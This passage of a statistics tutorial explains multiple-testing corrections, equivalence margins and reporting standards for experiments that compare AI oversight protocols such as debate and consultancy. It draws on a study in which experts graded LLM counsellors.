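The invented experiment compares two protocols, debate and critique assistance, with consultancy. If the researchers test leniency, discrimination and distance from the reference grade for each comparison, they run six tests. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be about 26%.

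The simplest protection against false positives from multiple testing is to name one primary contrast before collecting data. For a study of whether debate improves judgment, this should be the difference in discrimination between consultancy and debate. Researchers can test it at the full 0.05 threshold because it alone decides the main claim. They should correct the secondary contrasts for multiple testing or label them exploratory.

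Holm's correction is a good default. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. No adjusted value may be smaller than the one before it. With two tests and p-values of 0.02 and 0.04, both adjusted values are 0.04, so both results remain significant at the 0.05 level. The Bonferroni correction doubles both p-values, giving 0.04 and 0.08, so only the first result remains significant. Holm's method gives the same protection against any false positive and never yields fewer significant results.

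*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a borderline result can depend on such choices. Fifteen counselling experts graded 18 simulated counselling sessions on five outcomes. The counsellor was GPT-4-turbo with a minimal prompt in six sessions, GPT-4-turbo with a structured prompt in another six, and Claude 3 Opus with the structured prompt in the remaining six.

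The structured prompt clearly improved GPT-4-turbo's grades on four outcomes. The fifth outcome was how well the counsellor handled a client's arguments against changing, and its result depended on the analysis. In the preregistered mixed model, the structured prompt raised this grade by 0.33, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. An analysis of paired differences with robust standard errors gave p = 0.048, which Holm's correction doubled to 0.096 because it was the second smallest of three p-values. A mixed model of the paired differences estimated a gain of only 0.24, with an adjusted p-value of 0.64, but an ordinal mixed model did show a difference.

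A team with no declared primary analysis could have published whichever result it preferred. Kiuchi and colleagues kept the preregistered model as the main analysis, said they had chosen the others after a preliminary look at the models, and called this contrast uncertain.

### No significant effect and no useful effect

The experts' grades for GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus with the structured prompt didn't differ significantly on any outcome. Kiuchi and colleagues state that this is not evidence of equivalence.

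To show that a difference is too small to matter, analysts need an equivalence margin, which limits gains as well as losses. The standard procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. At the 0.05 level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin as well as the data. Kiuchi and colleagues ran exploratory equivalence tests with a margin of half a standard deviation, which is about half a grade for partnership, a measure of how collaborative the counsellor was. GPT-4-turbo scored 0.24 grades higher than Claude 3 Opus on partnership, and the two still met the test's criterion for equivalence (p = 0.034). A margin of a quarter of a grade would have reversed that result. The researchers did not claim equivalence because they hadn't justified the margin beforehand.

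A margin stated in grades is easier to justify than one in standard deviations or log-odds. Suppose the organisation running the invented experiment decides that a change of less than 0.2 in the mean grade wouldn't justify using debate. For effects near zero, this margin corresponds to about 0.35 on the latent scale, or a conditional odds ratio of 1.4. If the estimated effect of debate were zero, the 90% interval would run from about −0.25 to 0.25 grades. That result would not be significant, but it also wouldn't rule out a useful effect, because the interval extends beyond 0.2.

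More grades from the same judges and items wouldn't give the study an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence when debate truly has no average effect. That would require the variance of the latent estimate to be about 0.014, and differences in how these judges and items respond to debate already contribute 0.016.

If the only question is whether debate brings a useful gain, only the upper end of the 90% interval matters, and it has to fall below 0.2 to rule one out. A margin for the mean grade doesn't cover discrimination, so a claim of no useful improvement in judgment needs its own margin, such as a change of 0.3 grades in the gap between the best and worst answers.

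### What to publish

When *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* reanalysed a study of adjustable display tables, it reproduced the p-values of the overall tests exactly but not the significant differences between pairs of conditions. The original paper hadn't specified details such as the correction for multiple tests. A report on an oversight experiment should therefore include:

- **Grade counts.** A table of how many times judges gave each grade under each protocol, broken down by reference grade. Readers can calculate mean grades and the chance of a higher grade from these counts, but not trustworthy standard errors.
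- **The design.** The numbers of judges, items and grades, how many grades each judge gave and each item received, and whether the same judges and items appeared under every protocol. For AI judges, the report should name the models and separate repeated runs from different models.
- **The model.** The full formula, the link, the coding of the protocols and the reference grade, the software version and any priors. For a bootstrap, this includes the unit of resampling.
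- **The estimates.** Coefficients and thresholds with their standard errors, and the variance of every random term. Readers need the variances to convert a conditional odds ratio into an averaged one and to plan the next study.
- **The readable effects.** Predicted grades, the difference in mean grade and the chance of a higher grade, each with an interval, the rule for ties and a note on whether the figures describe a typical judge and item or an average over all of them.
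- **The decisions made in advance.** The primary contrast, the correction for the others, the equivalence margin and the rules for simplifying a model that doesn't fit, with dates and any later changes.
- **Fitting problems.** Singular fits, failed convergence and the fallback that the researchers used. Kiuchi and colleagues report that adding one random term made three of their five models singular, and they therefore didn't rely on those models.
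- **Sensitivity analyses.** Results with another link, with a different spread for each protocol and with a linear model, including any that disagree with the main result. Analyses that the researchers chose after seeing the data need a label.
- **Data and code.** One row per grade, with anonymous codes for judges and items, the reference grade, the protocol and the order of presentation. With such a file, a reader of the concept-name study could add the missing random terms and see how far the narrow intervals widen.
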